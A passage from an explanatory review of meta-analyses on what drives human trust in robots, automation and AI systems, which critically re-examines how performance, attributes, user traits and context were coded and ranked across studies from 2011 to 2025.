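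These mistakes affect 11 of the 19 performance correlations and 15 of the 22 attribute correlations. Those 15 average almost exactly zero, which probably helps explain why the published figure for attributes is only .03. If we leave Ross out and count the remaining studies equally, the wide gap disappears, with averages of .31 for performance and .36 for attributes. This doesn't show that attributes matter more, since counting studies equally gives a tiny study as much influence as a large one. If we also leave out the two automation studies, the only performance results left are Looije and colleagues' .20 and Kidd and Breazeal's −.44, which have opposite signs.

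The correlations therefore cannot support ranking performance above attributes. The case for performance in the 2011 analysis depends on the experiments, mainly Ross's.

### Human factors

Correctly labelled, Ross's correlations are evidence about users, and they suggest that the traits she measured matter little. Among the 296 people with teammates, trust correlated .18 with a favourable attitude to everyday automation and −.10 with trust in other people. Its correlations with four measures of the tendency to see human qualities in things were between −.07 and .10. The largest of these correlations corresponds to about 3% of the variation in trust, compared with 14% for reliability in the same experiment.

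Age may be an exception. The experimental average for human factors, −0.02, comes from two studies. Kidd found almost no difference between men and women (0.01). Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara asked about robots in the home and found that young adults trusted them considerably more than older adults did. Hancock and colleagues list this effect as −0.88, which is negative only because of the direction of the comparison and is larger in size than the 0.71 for performance.

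The average of −0.02 is hard to explain, because Kidd's 0.01 would need about 97% of the weight to offset the age study's −0.88. If weight depended on sample size, the age study would have had only about seven of the 202 participants. Equal weights would give −0.44, about the same size as the average for attributes. Whatever the weights, the figure combines gender with age.

Hancock and colleagues attribute the weak results for users' characteristics to a shortage of studies and do not claim that these characteristics are unimportant. They call for experiments on experience, training, self-confidence, workload, personality and propensity to trust. They report similar gaps in research on culture, task complexity and even robots' false alarms, which are a performance factor. The group published an updated analysis in 2021.

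### What the studies could measure

Nearly all of the studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire given after a particular interaction. Hancock and colleagues point out that people's answers may not match what they do, and recommend adding behavioural measures, such as games in which participants decide how much to invest in a partner. Because a single rating cannot show how trust develops, these averages cannot be used to test whether performance matters more as people gain experience.

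In the Army report, Hancock and colleagues add the stronger warning that none of the studies required people to make themselves vulnerable to a robot. Participants either said whether they would trust one in a risky situation or acted out the decision in a simulation. The report describes the available data as "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers would do when a wrong decision could be fatal, as it could for those who left SWORD unused.

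## Later analyses by the same research group: automation in 2016, robots in 2021, AI in 2023

After 2011, Peter Hancock's research group, based mainly at the University of Central Florida, published three more meta-analyses of trust in machines, covering automation in general in 2016, robots again in 2021, and AI in 2023. In the experiments analyzed in 2016, users' characteristics affected trust almost as much as the machine's did, which complicates the impression that the series repeatedly confirmed that performance matters most.

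### Automation in 2016

Automation is any technology that does a job a person would otherwise do, such as an alarm, an autopilot or a program that recommends decisions. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), Schaefer and colleagues extended the earlier work on robots to all such technology. Schaefer, Billings and colleagues had argued in a 2014 Army report with the same main title that research on trust in automation should help explain trust in robots, because robots are partly automated. Including automation also gave the group more material, since it had rejected 78 papers in 2011 for being about trust in something other than a robot.

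Thirty studies supplied 164 experimental effects, and 16 studies supplied 63 correlations. In the correlational studies, trust had an average correlation (r) of .41 with features of the automation and .16 with features of the user, which correspond to about 17% and 3% of the variation in trust. In the experiments, the average effects (g) were 0.53 for the automation and 0.49 for the user, equivalent to correlations of about .26 and .24.

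The experimental gap of 0.04 is too small to support a ranking. Even if every study estimated the same true effect, distinguishing 0.53 from 0.49 with 95% confidence would take nearly 20,000 participants in the experiments on machines and the same number in the experiments on users. About 100 participants in each group of studies would be enough to distinguish a correlation of .41 from one of .16.

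The 2011 analysis had the opposite pattern, with the machine leading the user by 0.69 in the experiments but only .15 in the correlations, compared with 0.04 and .25 in 2016. The 2011 experimental estimate for users came from two studies, one on gender and one on age, and is hard to reproduce from their results. The 2016 estimate therefore deserves more weight, and it removes most of the experimental evidence that users matter much less than machines.

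The experimental and correlational results in 2016 may differ so much because researchers compared more extreme groups of users than of machines. Pustejovsky's work on converting effect sizes shows that an experimental effect depends on how far apart the two conditions are. If trust rises in a straight line with each factor, and both kinds of study measure the same relationship, a correlation of .41 would produce a g of 0.53 when the machines differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. A correlation of .16 would produce a g of 0.49 only when the users differ by about 3.0 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the average person in the top sixth of the population and the average person in the bottom sixth. An experimenter who compares experts with complete beginners might get a gap that large, but two operators on the same shift would rarely differ so much.

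The two sets of studies may also have tested different things. A researcher can give some people training and withhold it from others, but can only measure their personality. If training affects trust more than personality does, experiments will give a larger average for users. The group's experimental category, which it calls "pairwise", can also include comparisons between existing groups of people, as it did in 2011 with young and old adults. Such groups differ in many ways besides age, so comparing them gives weaker evidence of cause than randomly assigning people to a reliable or an unreliable alarm.

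Correlational studies can also exaggerate the machine's importance. Ratings of an alarm's reliability overlap with trust questionnaires more than a user's age or personality score does, and a person in a generous mood may rate both reliability and trust highly. Some of the gap between .41 and .16 could therefore come from measurement. The 2016 figures don't show how much, but the experiments, which are less prone to this problem, show almost no gap.

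Schaefer and colleagues found too few environmental effects to average, so they could not compare the setting's effect on trust with the effects of the machine and the user. The averages of 0.53 and .41 also combine performance with attributes. An experiment on an alarm's accuracy and one on its voice would both count as automation-related, so these averages can't show whether performance matters more than appearance or manner.

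### Robots again in 2021

In *Evolving Trust in Robots*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) updated the group's 2011 robot analysis with qualifying articles from roughly the next ten years and compared the old results with the new. They reported that several more factors now had a statistically significant influence on trust, and they found significant factors related to the human, the robot and the context.

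According to the summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a later paper on rehabilitation with robots, robot factors still had more impact on trust than human factors, but human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, were now significant too.

Satisfaction is an awkward example of a human factor because it can depend on the robot. Suppose a rehabilitation robot keeps miscounting a patient's exercises, and the patient becomes dissatisfied and stops trusting it. An analyst who classes satisfaction as a human factor will record a link between the user and trust, although the robot's poor performance was the cause. If the patient is dissatisfied because the robot is rude, the cause is an attribute of the robot. In both cases the dissatisfaction develops during use, unlike age or propensity to trust, which the patient brings to the first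 session. Counting satisfaction as a human factor therefore makes users' characteristics look more important than they are and could hide part of the effect of performance.

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues also concluded that their results validated the three broad categories. The results do support the idea that users, robots and circumstances can all affect trust. They give weaker support for dividing the factors in this particular way, because most reasonable schemes would have at least one significant factor in every category. For instance, a scheme that placed satisfaction among the consequences of performance would probably pass the same test.

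The 2011 analysis misclassified 26 correlations from Ross's dissertation, including 11 counted as evidence about performance. If the group did not recode them when it built on the 2011 data, the errors would have carried over into the new averages, though newer studies would have diluted them. The 2021 paper's reference list includes at least two studies from the 2011 analysis, by Looije and colleagues and by Scopelliti and colleagues, along with many papers published after 2010 on subjects such as a robot's gaze, its reliability and the effect of blame.

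*Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, still ranks the influences on trust as in 2011, with the robot first, the environment second and the human third. Even in the 2011 analysis, the environment clearly outranked the human only in the experiments.

### AI in 2023

The most recent of these analyses, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), used data from 65 articles. It covers four kinds of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, which have no body. The journal issue is from 2023, but the paper came out online in May 2021, so it includes no studies of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The chatbots it covers were much less capable than current ones.

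The group's rules for including studies appear in the slides of a talk to the US National Academies by Hancock (2021), in *Trust in AI*:

- The article came from a peer-reviewed journal or conference proceedings, and was in English or had an English translation.
- Trust in AI was the outcome in at least one of its analyses.
- It gave enough statistics to calculate an effect size.
- Its participants were adults and did not come from a vulnerable group, such as medical patients.
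- The same data could count only once, even if they had appeared in several publications.

The averages leave out patients, who are among the people with the most at stake. A healthy volunteer who reads about an algorithm that diagnoses cancer risks nothing if it is wrong, but a patient might lose the chance of early treatment. The averages may therefore not apply to people who have to depend on AI for their health.

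Kaplan and colleagues found that all the categories they examined were significant predictors of trust, including the user's characteristics and abilities, the AI's performance and attributes, and the task. Reliability and anthropomorphism were both significant. The researchers stressed that some of the influential factors "have no bearing on AI performance", a noticeable change from 2011, when the group emphasised the robot's performance as the greatest influence on trust.

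Performance could still predict trust much better than the other categories, even though all of them are significant. A result is significant when its confidence interval excludes zero, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose reliability has an average correlation with trust of .50, with an interval from .30 to .70, and human likeness has one of .10, with an interval from .05 to .15. Both are significant, but reliability is associated with 25% of the variation in trust and human likeness with 1%. The finding that every category is significant does count against the claim that only performance matters, and against the 2011 correlation of .03 for attributes, which suggested that they had almost no connection with trust.

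Factors unrelated to performance also matter for safety, because designers can use them to raise trust in a system without improving it. If an alarm is right 70% of the time and a company gives it a warm human voice, its operators may start to trust it as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Kaplan and colleagues write that designers can use their findings to produce higher or lower trust, as needed. In his talk, Hancock warned that people could use the group's model to increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

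He also told the National Academies that reliability remained critical to trust in AI, but asked how researchers could establish objective levels of it. They can count an alarm's correct alerts, false alarms and misses, but a chatbot's answer can be partly right, or right but unhelpful, and the same chatbot may be good at arithmetic and bad at history. Two experiments might each compare a "reliable" chatbot with an "unreliable" one, with a difference in quality five times as large in one experiment as in the other. The average of their effects would then be a poor guide to how much trust a given improvement would gain.

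Hancock described the rigorous research on trust in AI as "threadbare" and said more studies were needed to make the results stable. He thought the most neglected subjects were perhaps teamwork between people and AI and the effects of context.

### Four analyses, but fewer than four confirmations

| Analysis | Machines | Studies | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues (2011) | Robots | 11 with experiments, 10 with correlations | Performance ahead of attributes (d 0.71 and 0.47; r .34 and .03); robot ahead of user (d 0.67 and −0.02; r .24 and .09) |
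| Schaefer and colleagues (2016) | All automation | 30 with experiments, 16 with correlations | Machine well ahead of user in correlations (r .41 and .16), about level in experiments (g 0.53 and 0.49) |
| *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) | Robots | The 2011 analysis plus newer articles | Robot still ahead of user, but more human factors significant |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2023) | Chatbots, robots, vehicles and plain algorithms | 65 articles | All categories significant, including factors unrelated to performance |

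The four main results do not all test the same claim. The 2011 figures compare performance with other features of the machine. The 2016 figures and the 2021 ranking compare the machine with its user, and the machine could matter more than its user largely because of its appearance or physical presence. The main 2023 result is that many kinds of factor matter. Only the 2011 comparison, then, is evidence on whether accuracy affects trust more than appearance does. Its correlations are unusable, and its experimental evidence comes mainly from Ross.

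The analyses also share authors. Hancock worked on all of them, and all four people who wrote the AI analysis had worked on the 2021 analysis of robots. Four of the seven people who wrote the 2014 Army report on automation had also worked on the 2011 analysis, which had six authors. A group can properly update its own work, and the experience probably helps, but researchers who have already decided how to classify something are less likely than outsiders to reconsider it.

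Their classification has also stayed much the same. According to Hancock's slides, the categories in the AI analysis came from the group's earlier model, whereas the kinds of AI came from the literature. A doubtful decision, such as the 2011 decision to count a robot's speed as performance, could therefore affect several analyses in the same way. If a later analysis also counted speed as performance, its result for performance would have the same flaw, however many new studies it included.

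Some of the underlying studies probably also overlap. Robots are one of the four kinds of AI in the 2023 analysis, so a study of trust in a robot could have qualified for both the 2021 and 2023 analyses. The two automation studies with the highest performance correlations in the 2011 analysis would have belonged in the 2016 analysis too, and including them again would have helped raise its average for machines.

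A simple calculation shows how much overlap can matter. Suppose four analyses each average the same number of equally large studies, and any two of them have a third of their studies in common. Their sampling errors then have a correlation of 1/3. If each analysis alone has a sampling variance of *v*, the variance of the average of all four is

*v* × (1 + 3 × 1/3)/4 = *v*/2.

Two independent analyses would also give *v*/2, so in this case four analyses reduce chance error only as much as two independent ones. The real overlap may be larger or smaller than a third. The calculation also covers only chance error, and averaging would not remove a classification mistake that all four share.

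The AI analysis may have left out Ross's experiment, the main support for performance in 2011, because its rules required articles to come from a journal or a conference and Ross's experiment was in a dissertation. However, another rule excluded dissertation data only if the same data also appeared in an article, which suggests that the group may have accepted some dissertations. If the analysis did leave out Ross, its significant result for reliability came from other experiments and adds new evidence that performance matters, though it still doesn't show that performance matters most.

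The group's work therefore supports the claim that machines matter more than users perhaps twice, with the 2016 experiments as an exception. It supports the claim that performance matters more than a machine's other features once, in 2011. Other researchers can test both claims, since Hancock says that the data behind the AI analysis are open to inspection. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues followed a similar procedure with robot studies from 2011 to 2020 in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, and found that studies of performance were the most likely to show increases in trust.

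### Trust between people

The group has also applied its scheme to trust between people. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) screened 5,048 documents and kept the 338 that met their criteria, which were published between 1974 and 2018. They extracted 2,125 correlations but only 60 experimental effects. Their categories were the person who trusts, the person trusted and their shared context, which correspond to the user, the machine and the setting.

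In the experiments, only reputation and closeness significantly influenced how trustworthy people seemed. People trusted someone with a good reputation more than someone with a poor one (d = 0.37), and someone close to them more than someone less close (d = 0.22). Attractiveness (d = −0.04) and proximity (d = 0.08) made almost no difference. In the 2011 experiments, by contrast, people trusted a robot in the same room considerably more than one they saw remotely or on a screen.

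This does not mean that reputation matters more than performance, because none of the ten categories of experiments compared a competent person with an incompetent one, or a reliable person with an unreliable one. Besides reputation, the categories covered factors such as gender, membership of the same group and the level of risk. Reputation may include some information about past performance, but some studies in that category asked participants to rate their trust in someone after altruistic and dishonest behaviour, which reflect benevolence and integrity more than ability.

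The correlational studies did cover performance. They also covered relationships at work, where the results depended on whether people were judging a subordinate or a supervisor.

| Factor | Trust in anyone (r) | Trust in a subordinate (r) | Trust in a supervisor (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the person trusted | .32 | .58 | .57 |
| Performance of the person trusted | .28 | .38 | .45 |
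| Communication | .34 | .35 | .37 |
| Shared understanding of the work | .42 | .39 | .31 |
| Team cohesion | .37 | .31 | .44 |

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues argue that automation usually has a subordinate role, so the column for managers' trust in subordinates offers the best available comparison with machines. Reliability has the highest correlation there, followed by the manager's own engagement (.46). For supervisors, expertise and reliability both have correlations of .57, and personality and reputation are close behind at .52. An AI system that assigns work or evaluates staff is more like a supervisor, so its apparent personality might affect trust more than an alarm's does.

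Trust between people is related about as strongly to integrity and benevolence as to ability. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues cite an earlier workplace meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues, in which trust correlated .67 with ability, .67 with integrity and .63 with benevolence. This fits Lee and See's argument that performance should be more important for machines, which have no intentions, but the support is indirect because nobody in these studies was judging a machine.

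Correlational studies and experiments again gave different results. Membership of the same group had a correlation of .57 with trust, one of the strongest in the analysis. In experiments its effect was 0.21, equivalent to a correlation of only about .10, and not significant. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues were surprised by the difference and could not easily explain it. One reason may be that groups in experiments can be little more than labels, without the years of shared experience that real groups have. As with the automation results, the correlation alone would be a poor guide to how much changing the factor would change trust.

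Correlations also don't show whether performance causes trust or trust causes performance. Colquitt and colleagues treated job performance as a consequence of trust and found a correlation of .33, while Hancock, Kessler and colleagues treated performance as a cause and found .28. Both could be right, since a manager may trust a good employee more and an employee may work better when trusted. An operator's trust does not make an alarm more accurate, so experiments and records of the alarm's actual errors largely avoid this problem. But an operator who trusts the alarm may overlook some of its mistakes and rate it more reliable than it is. Studies that correlate trust with perceived reliability will then count part of the effect of trust as an effect of performance.

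## Meta-analyses by other research groups

Researchers outside Hancock's group have pooled the evidence using their own categories and mostly newer studies, and they disagree about where performance ranks. In the largest of these analyses, performance is the weakest predictor of trust among five features of AI systems. In another, on AI assistants, it predicts trust almost as strongly as the top predictor. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counted as performance and how the original studies were designed.

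### Performance behind other features of AI

Yu (2025) searched seven databases for research on trust in AI published up to April 2023. The search was part of *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, a doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Of 1,191 records, 104 articles had usable data, covering 120 studies and 592 effect sizes. Yu defined AI as software that can learn and adapt, which excludes the fixed alarms and pump controllers used in older experiments. The search ended too early to capture much research on ChatGPT and similar systems.

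Yu converted every result to a correlation and then corrected it for measurement error. People answer questionnaires a little inconsistently, and this random error weakens the correlation between any two questionnaires. The corrected correlation, ρ, is the original correlation divided by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the consistency of the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a correlation of .50 between two questionnaires that each have a consistency of .88 becomes .50/.88, or .57.

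| Factor | What it covers | Studies (k) | ρ with trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | Belief that the AI is competent | 8 | .70 | .61 to .79 |
| Attitude toward technology | Liking for technology in general | 8 | .65 | .37 to .93 |
| Social influence | Belief that important people think one should use the AI | 9 | .57 | .49 to .65 |
| Information quality | Richness, precision and personalisation of the AI's output | 23 | .37 | .26 to .48 |
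| Anthropomorphism | Perceived human qualities | 27 | .32 | .22 to .42 |
| Interaction quality | Immediacy and responsiveness | 11 | .31 | .10 to .53 |
| Transparency | How far users can see the AI's workings | 66 | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| Propensity to trust | General tendency to trust | 12 | .25 | .09 to .41 |
| Performance | Accuracy, reliability, usefulness, ease of use | 68 | .24 | .18 to .30 |
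| Experience with AI | Familiarity and expertise | 24 | .20 | .09 to .31 |
| Age | | 22 | −.01 | −.07 to .04 |

More studies have examined performance than any other factor, yet it is associated with only about 6% of the variation in trust, compared with 14% for information quality. Yu's correction for measurement error raises correlations between questionnaires more than results from experiments, because Yu treated experimental conditions as perfectly measured. But performance also ranks last of the five AI features without the correction, with a correlation of .23, so the correction does not explain the order.

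Most of the differences between those five features are too small to support a ranking. If we treat two averages as independent, the margin of error on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For information quality and performance this is √(.11² + .06²), or .13, so the difference of .13 has an interval from about zero to .26. Anthropomorphism exceeds performance by .08, with an interval from −.04 to .20, and this difference halves if we leave out one unusually strong study of chatbots. Transparency exceeds performance by only .02. There is therefore weak evidence that information quality matters more than performance. The data are compatible with performance being level with the other three features, but they don't support the idea that it is ahead of them.

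Social influence predicts trust more strongly than performance does. The difference is .33, with an interval from .23 to .43, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But people who report that everyone they respect wants them to use an AI system may say so partly because they already trust it.

The figure of .65 for attitude toward technology is harder to believe. Yu also averaged 20 studies of attitudes toward AI itself and found a correlation with trust of only .25, with an interval from .13 to .36. It would be strange if liking technology in general predicted trust in an AI system far better than liking AI did. The eight studies behind the higher figure probably differ from the others in some way that strengthens the correlation, such as using similar wording to measure attitudes and trust.

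Performance predicts trust clearly better than users' age, gender and education, which all have correlations with trust close to zero. It predicts trust about as well as users' propensity to trust and their attitudes toward AI. An employer predicting which staff will trust a new system could therefore probably ignore their age, but not how trusting they are.

The correlations also vary widely around these averages. Yu estimates that the true correlation with trust lies between −.09 and .56 for performance in the middle 80% of settings, and between .00 and .64 for anthropomorphism. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen setting from the performance studies would have a larger correlation than one from the anthropomorphism studies about 41% of the time, even though the average for performance is lower.

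Yu's best evidence for the importance of competence is that trust in AI correlated .70 with perceived ability, but only .27 with perceived benevolence and .20 with perceived integrity. In Colquitt's meta-analysis of trust between people at work, benevolence and integrity were almost as closely related to trust as ability was. Lee and See's argument about machines without intentions predicts this wider gap for AI. But perceived ability is not actual performance, and it is very close to trust itself.

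### How study design changes the estimate

Yu's average of .24 combines a ρ of .36 between performance and trust in correlational studies (interval .25 to .47) with a ρ of .15 in experimental studies (.09 to .20). The experimental figure is equivalent to a d of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 in the 2011 robot experiments.

Schaefer and colleagues' 2016 analysis of automation showed the same pattern. Again, a likely reason is that people's ratings of a machine's performance overlap with their ratings of trust, which inflates the correlational results.

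Yu also ran a meta-regression, which tests whether a feature of the studies predicts the size of their effects. It found no significant difference between the designs (F = 0.27), which casts some doubt on the gap between their averages. This result is surprising because the two intervals are so far apart, but weighting may explain it. Yu's averages give large studies much more weight, whereas a random-effects meta-regression weights studies nearly equally when their results vary this much. A few large studies could therefore produce a gap between the averages even if the designs differ little across most studies.

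The label "experimental" also seems to cover any effect from an experiment, even if the researchers did not vary the factor in question. Of the 24 effects for experience with AI, 19 came from experimental studies, although researchers normally measure people's experience rather than assign it. Some of the 29 "experimental" effects for performance may likewise be ratings that participants gave during an experiment on something else.

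Study design affects the ranking because researchers study different factors in different ways. Transparency is easy to manipulate by showing an explanation to some people and withholding it from others, and 61 of its 66 effects came from experiments, compared with 29 of 68 for performance. Comparing the overall averages of .26 and .24 gives performance an advantage because more of its evidence comes from non-experimental studies, which produce higher correlations.

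| Factor | ρ in correlational studies | ρ in experimental studies |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | .47 | .25 |
| Interaction quality | .42 | .09 |
| Performance | .36 | .15 |
| Experience with AI | .47 | .09 |

Among experimental studies alone, the average for transparency is .10 higher than the average for performance, with an interval from about .03 to .17. If correlational studies supplied about 5% of the participants for performance, as they do for transparency, its average would be .05 × .36 + .95 × .15, or .16. Explanations therefore seem to have raised trust more than the differences in performance that experimenters happened to choose. This doesn't show that explanations are the better way to raise trust, because nobody matched the size of the changes in transparency and performance.

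Yu also separated studies by how they measured trust. Performance had a ρ of .28 with trust as an attitude, .23 with the intention to rely on the AI, and .14 with behaviour such as following its advice. The interval for the gap between attitude and behaviour runs from about .03 to .25, although the meta-regression again found no significant difference. The gap closely matches Patton and Wickens's finding that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

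Attitudes and behaviour were only loosely related, with a ρ of .26. If performance affected behaviour solely by changing attitudes, we would expect performance and behaviour to correlate at about .28 × .26, or .07. The actual correlation of .14 suggests that people may follow a better system without feeling much more trust in it. Some of the difference could also arise because people who are usually right agree more often with an accurate aid even if they ignore it, a problem that also complicated Ross's first experiment.

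Whether an AI or a person did the task showed the opposite pattern, with hardly any relation to attitudes (.07) but a strong one to behaviour (.47, with an interval from .30 to .65). In the studies that observed behaviour, who gave the advice mattered more than how good it was. However, the .47 is based on only ten studies, compared with 13 for performance, and the two sets of studies may have used different tasks.

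People who trusted an AI more tended to do worse at the task. The average correlation between trust and success was −.38, based on four effect sizes from two articles. Participants designed meals with AI advice in one article and classified items in the other. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Yu warns that this result may depend on how the researchers set up the tasks.

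Performance was more strongly related to trust in studies conducted in person (.40) than in those conducted online (.21). People who use a system in a laboratory may have more chance to notice its mistakes, which would fit the theory that performance influences trust through experience. But the seven in-person studies had only 638 participants, and the interval for the difference runs from −.02 to .40, which includes zero.

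The in-person studies were also much smaller, averaging about 90 people compared with about 430 online. Among studies of performance, smaller ones tended to report larger correlations (p = .004), which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Yu considered publication bias unlikely, based mainly on tests that combined all the factors, but the test for performance alone gives some reason to think that .24 is too high.

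### AI assistants, at work and for fun

Performance does better in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which covers chatbots, voice assistants and other conversational AI. Zhang and colleagues pooled 65 articles from 2015 to mid-2024, three of them in Chinese, with 106 effect sizes and 44,803 participants. Their search terms included "generative AI", so the analysis could include newer systems than Yu's.

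| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Social influence | .445 |
| Social presence (the feeling of being with someone) | .440 |
| Product performance | .430 |
| Perceived usefulness | .421 |
| Perceived risk | −.344 |
| Perceived ease of use | .315 |
| Anthropomorphism | .281 |

The first four factors are too close to rank. Distinguishing .445 from .430 would take about 22,000 people in the studies of social influence and another 22,000 in the studies of performance, even if every study of a factor had the same true effect, and the results actually varied widely between studies. Performance leads anthropomorphism by a larger margin, .15, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly advise designers to put function first and use human likeness in moderation.

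That lead depends on what people use the assistant for. Zhang and colleagues separated practical uses, such as healthcare, finance and hospitality, from uses for enjoyment, where they placed retail and household assistants.

| Use | Performance and trust (r) | Anthropomorphism and trust (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | .577 | .158 |
| For enjoyment | .289 | .348 |

For practical uses, performance is associated with about 33% of the variation in trust and anthropomorphism with about 2%. For enjoyment, performance is associated with 8% and anthropomorphism with 12%. The difference between the two kinds of use was statistically significant for both factors. This makes sense if people judge a machine by how well it does what they want from it. Someone asking a bank's chatbot to move money wants the transfer to be correct, whereas someone chatting to a speaker in the kitchen may mainly want pleasant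 company.

The division is rough, since a shopper may care a lot whether a retail assistant finds the right product. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to banking or entertainment, so the two sets of studies may differ in other ways. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that whether performance is the strongest predictor of trust depends on what the system is used for. Much of the older research was on alarms and autopilots, which are firmly on the practical side.

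The correlations differed in strength between cultures but kept the same order. In studies from countries that Zhang and colleagues classed as Eastern, such as China, Japan and India, performance correlated .485 with trust and anthropomorphism .346. In Western countries, such as the US, the UK and Australia, the correlations were .227 and .177. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Eastern users are more inclined to trust efficient and reliable systems. However, trust's correlations with perceived usefulness, social presence and the intention to use an assistant were also stronger in the Eastern studies. Because nearly all the correlations were stronger, the cause may be how people answer questionnaires or which products researchers chose, rather than a special concern with performance.

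There is also a problem with how Zhang and colleagues obtained some of their correlations. Many of the original studies reported only regression weights, which estimate the effect of one factor with others held constant. Zhang and colleagues converted a positive weight β to a correlation with the formula

r = 0.98β + 0.05.

In the earlier example, perceived ability and warmth correlated .35 and .30 with trust but had regression weights of .27 and .14. The formula converts those weights into correlations of .31 and .19, widening the true gap of .05 to about .13, because it cannot undo the effect of holding the other factor constant. In a different study, it could narrow the gap instead. Differences of a few hundredths between factors in this analysis therefore mean very little, though this distortion alone probably could not produce the difference between .577 and .158.

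### What counts as performance

Yu categorized the same measurements differently from Zhang and colleagues. Following research on why people adopt new software, Yu counted perceived usefulness and ease of use as performance, while Zhang and colleagues gave each its own category. Yu also counted social presence as part of anthropomorphism, which Zhang and colleagues treated as separate.

These choices can make a large difference to how factors rank. If we sort Zhang and colleagues' results as Yu would, performance averages .39 (from .430, .421 and .315) and anthropomorphism averages .36 (from .281 and .440). Performance's lead shrinks from .15 to .03, though the data are the same. These simple averages ignore how many studies each factor had.

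Yu's categories may also explain why performance came last. Ease of use is not really part of how well a machine does its task, since a medical program can be easy to use and still miss tumours. Precision is close to accuracy, but Yu counted it as information quality. For a system that only supplies information, such as one that recommends hotels, the quality of the information is arguably its performance.

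We can test this by merging the categories. Weighted by the number of participants, the combined average for performance and information quality is

(24,906 × .24 + 4,566 × .37)/29,472 = .26.

This is level with transparency but below anthropomorphism (.32). Adding perceived ability, which is a belief about the machine rather than a feature of it, raises the average only to .29. The increase is small because the performance category is much larger than the other two.

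Taking ease of use out of the performance category doesn't help much either. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the correlation of ease of use with trust was about 73% as strong as that of performance. Suppose the same ratio held in Yu's studies, and half the evidence on performance was really about ease of use. The remaining half would then have an average *x* such that

½*x* + ½(0.73*x*) = .24,

which gives an *x* of about .28. That would equal anthropomorphism once the unusual chatbot study is gone, but would not overtake it. Yu's coding may well have cost performance a few places in the order, then, but more generous coding would produce a tie and not a clear lead.

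In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao pooled 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and human likeness in appearance, movement, personality and voice. They did not set out to compare human likeness with performance, so their result cannot show which is more strongly related to trust. But together with the correlations of .32 and .281 in the other analyses, it makes the .03 for attributes in the 2011 analysis look even less credible. Three teams have now found that people tend to trust machines more when they seem more human, though the correlations alone do not show that human likeness is the cause.

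### Robots and vulnerability

McKenna and colleagues appear at first to report the best result for performance. They sorted 21 studies into four situations to test whether the effect of a robot's design on trust depends on how the user is vulnerable. After removing four extreme results, they found these average effects:

| Situation | Average effect (g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The user relies on the robot for a task and is unsure how competent it is | 0.49 | 0.13 |
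| The robot asks for personal information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| The user could lose money in an economic game | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| The user is close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

McKenna and colleagues called the first situation "performance" and concluded that robot designers should concentrate on it. It was the only one of the four situations with an effect clearly different from zero, but a direct test found no significant difference between the four effects (p = .53). For instance, the gap of 0.23 between the first situation and the economic games has an interval from about −0.14 to 0.60, which includes zero.

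A more basic difficulty is that the "performance" in this analysis describes what the user was worried about, not what the researchers changed. Among the comparisons in the first category were these:

- a car's assistant with only a voice, or with the body of a small sociable robot (1.34)
- a health coach on a tablet, or in the form of a robot (0.63)
- a robot that made neutral comments during a game, or one that admitted weaknesses (0.81)
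- a robot that looked away from the user, or one that stared constantly (−0.55, among women)

None of the comparisons left in the category tested a more accurate robot against a less accurate one. The closest compared a robot whose program learned from the user with one whose program did not. The effect was very large (3.03), but it came from only 24 people, and McKenna and colleagues removed it as an outlier.

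Hancock and colleagues would class most of these as attribute factors. The result therefore suggests that a robot's voice, body and manner can considerably affect people's trust when they depend on it and don't know how good it is. This is quite different from the usual summary of the result. McKenna and colleagues also say that human-like features may explain the increases in trust. This fits the theory that people rely on appearances until they have seen more of a machine's performance.

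### Children and robots that make mistakes

Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, investigated whether children rank these factors differently from adults. They pooled 52 effect sizes from 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17, and distinguished social trust, such as telling a robot a secret, from competency trust, such as accepting its name for an unfamiliar object. In some studies of competency trust, children hear one robot name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, for example by calling a cup a ball, and then choose which robot to believe about something new.

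Most comparisons were between a more human-like and a more machine-like robot, or between a robot and a person. Human likeness had no clear effect on social trust (d = 0.18, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.38). Its average effect on competency trust was 0.17 when Stower and colleagues modelled competency trust alone, but −0.26 when they modelled it together with social trust. They take the second result as tentative evidence that a human-like robot seems less competent, perhaps because children expect more of it and are disappointed.

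The result on performance is stranger. In the model for competency trust alone, children trusted robots that made mistakes far more than robots that did not (d = 1.80, interval 0.40 to 3.20). Taken literally, this would mean that children find a robot more competent when it makes mistakes. In the combined model, the effect fell to 0.20 and was no longer significant.

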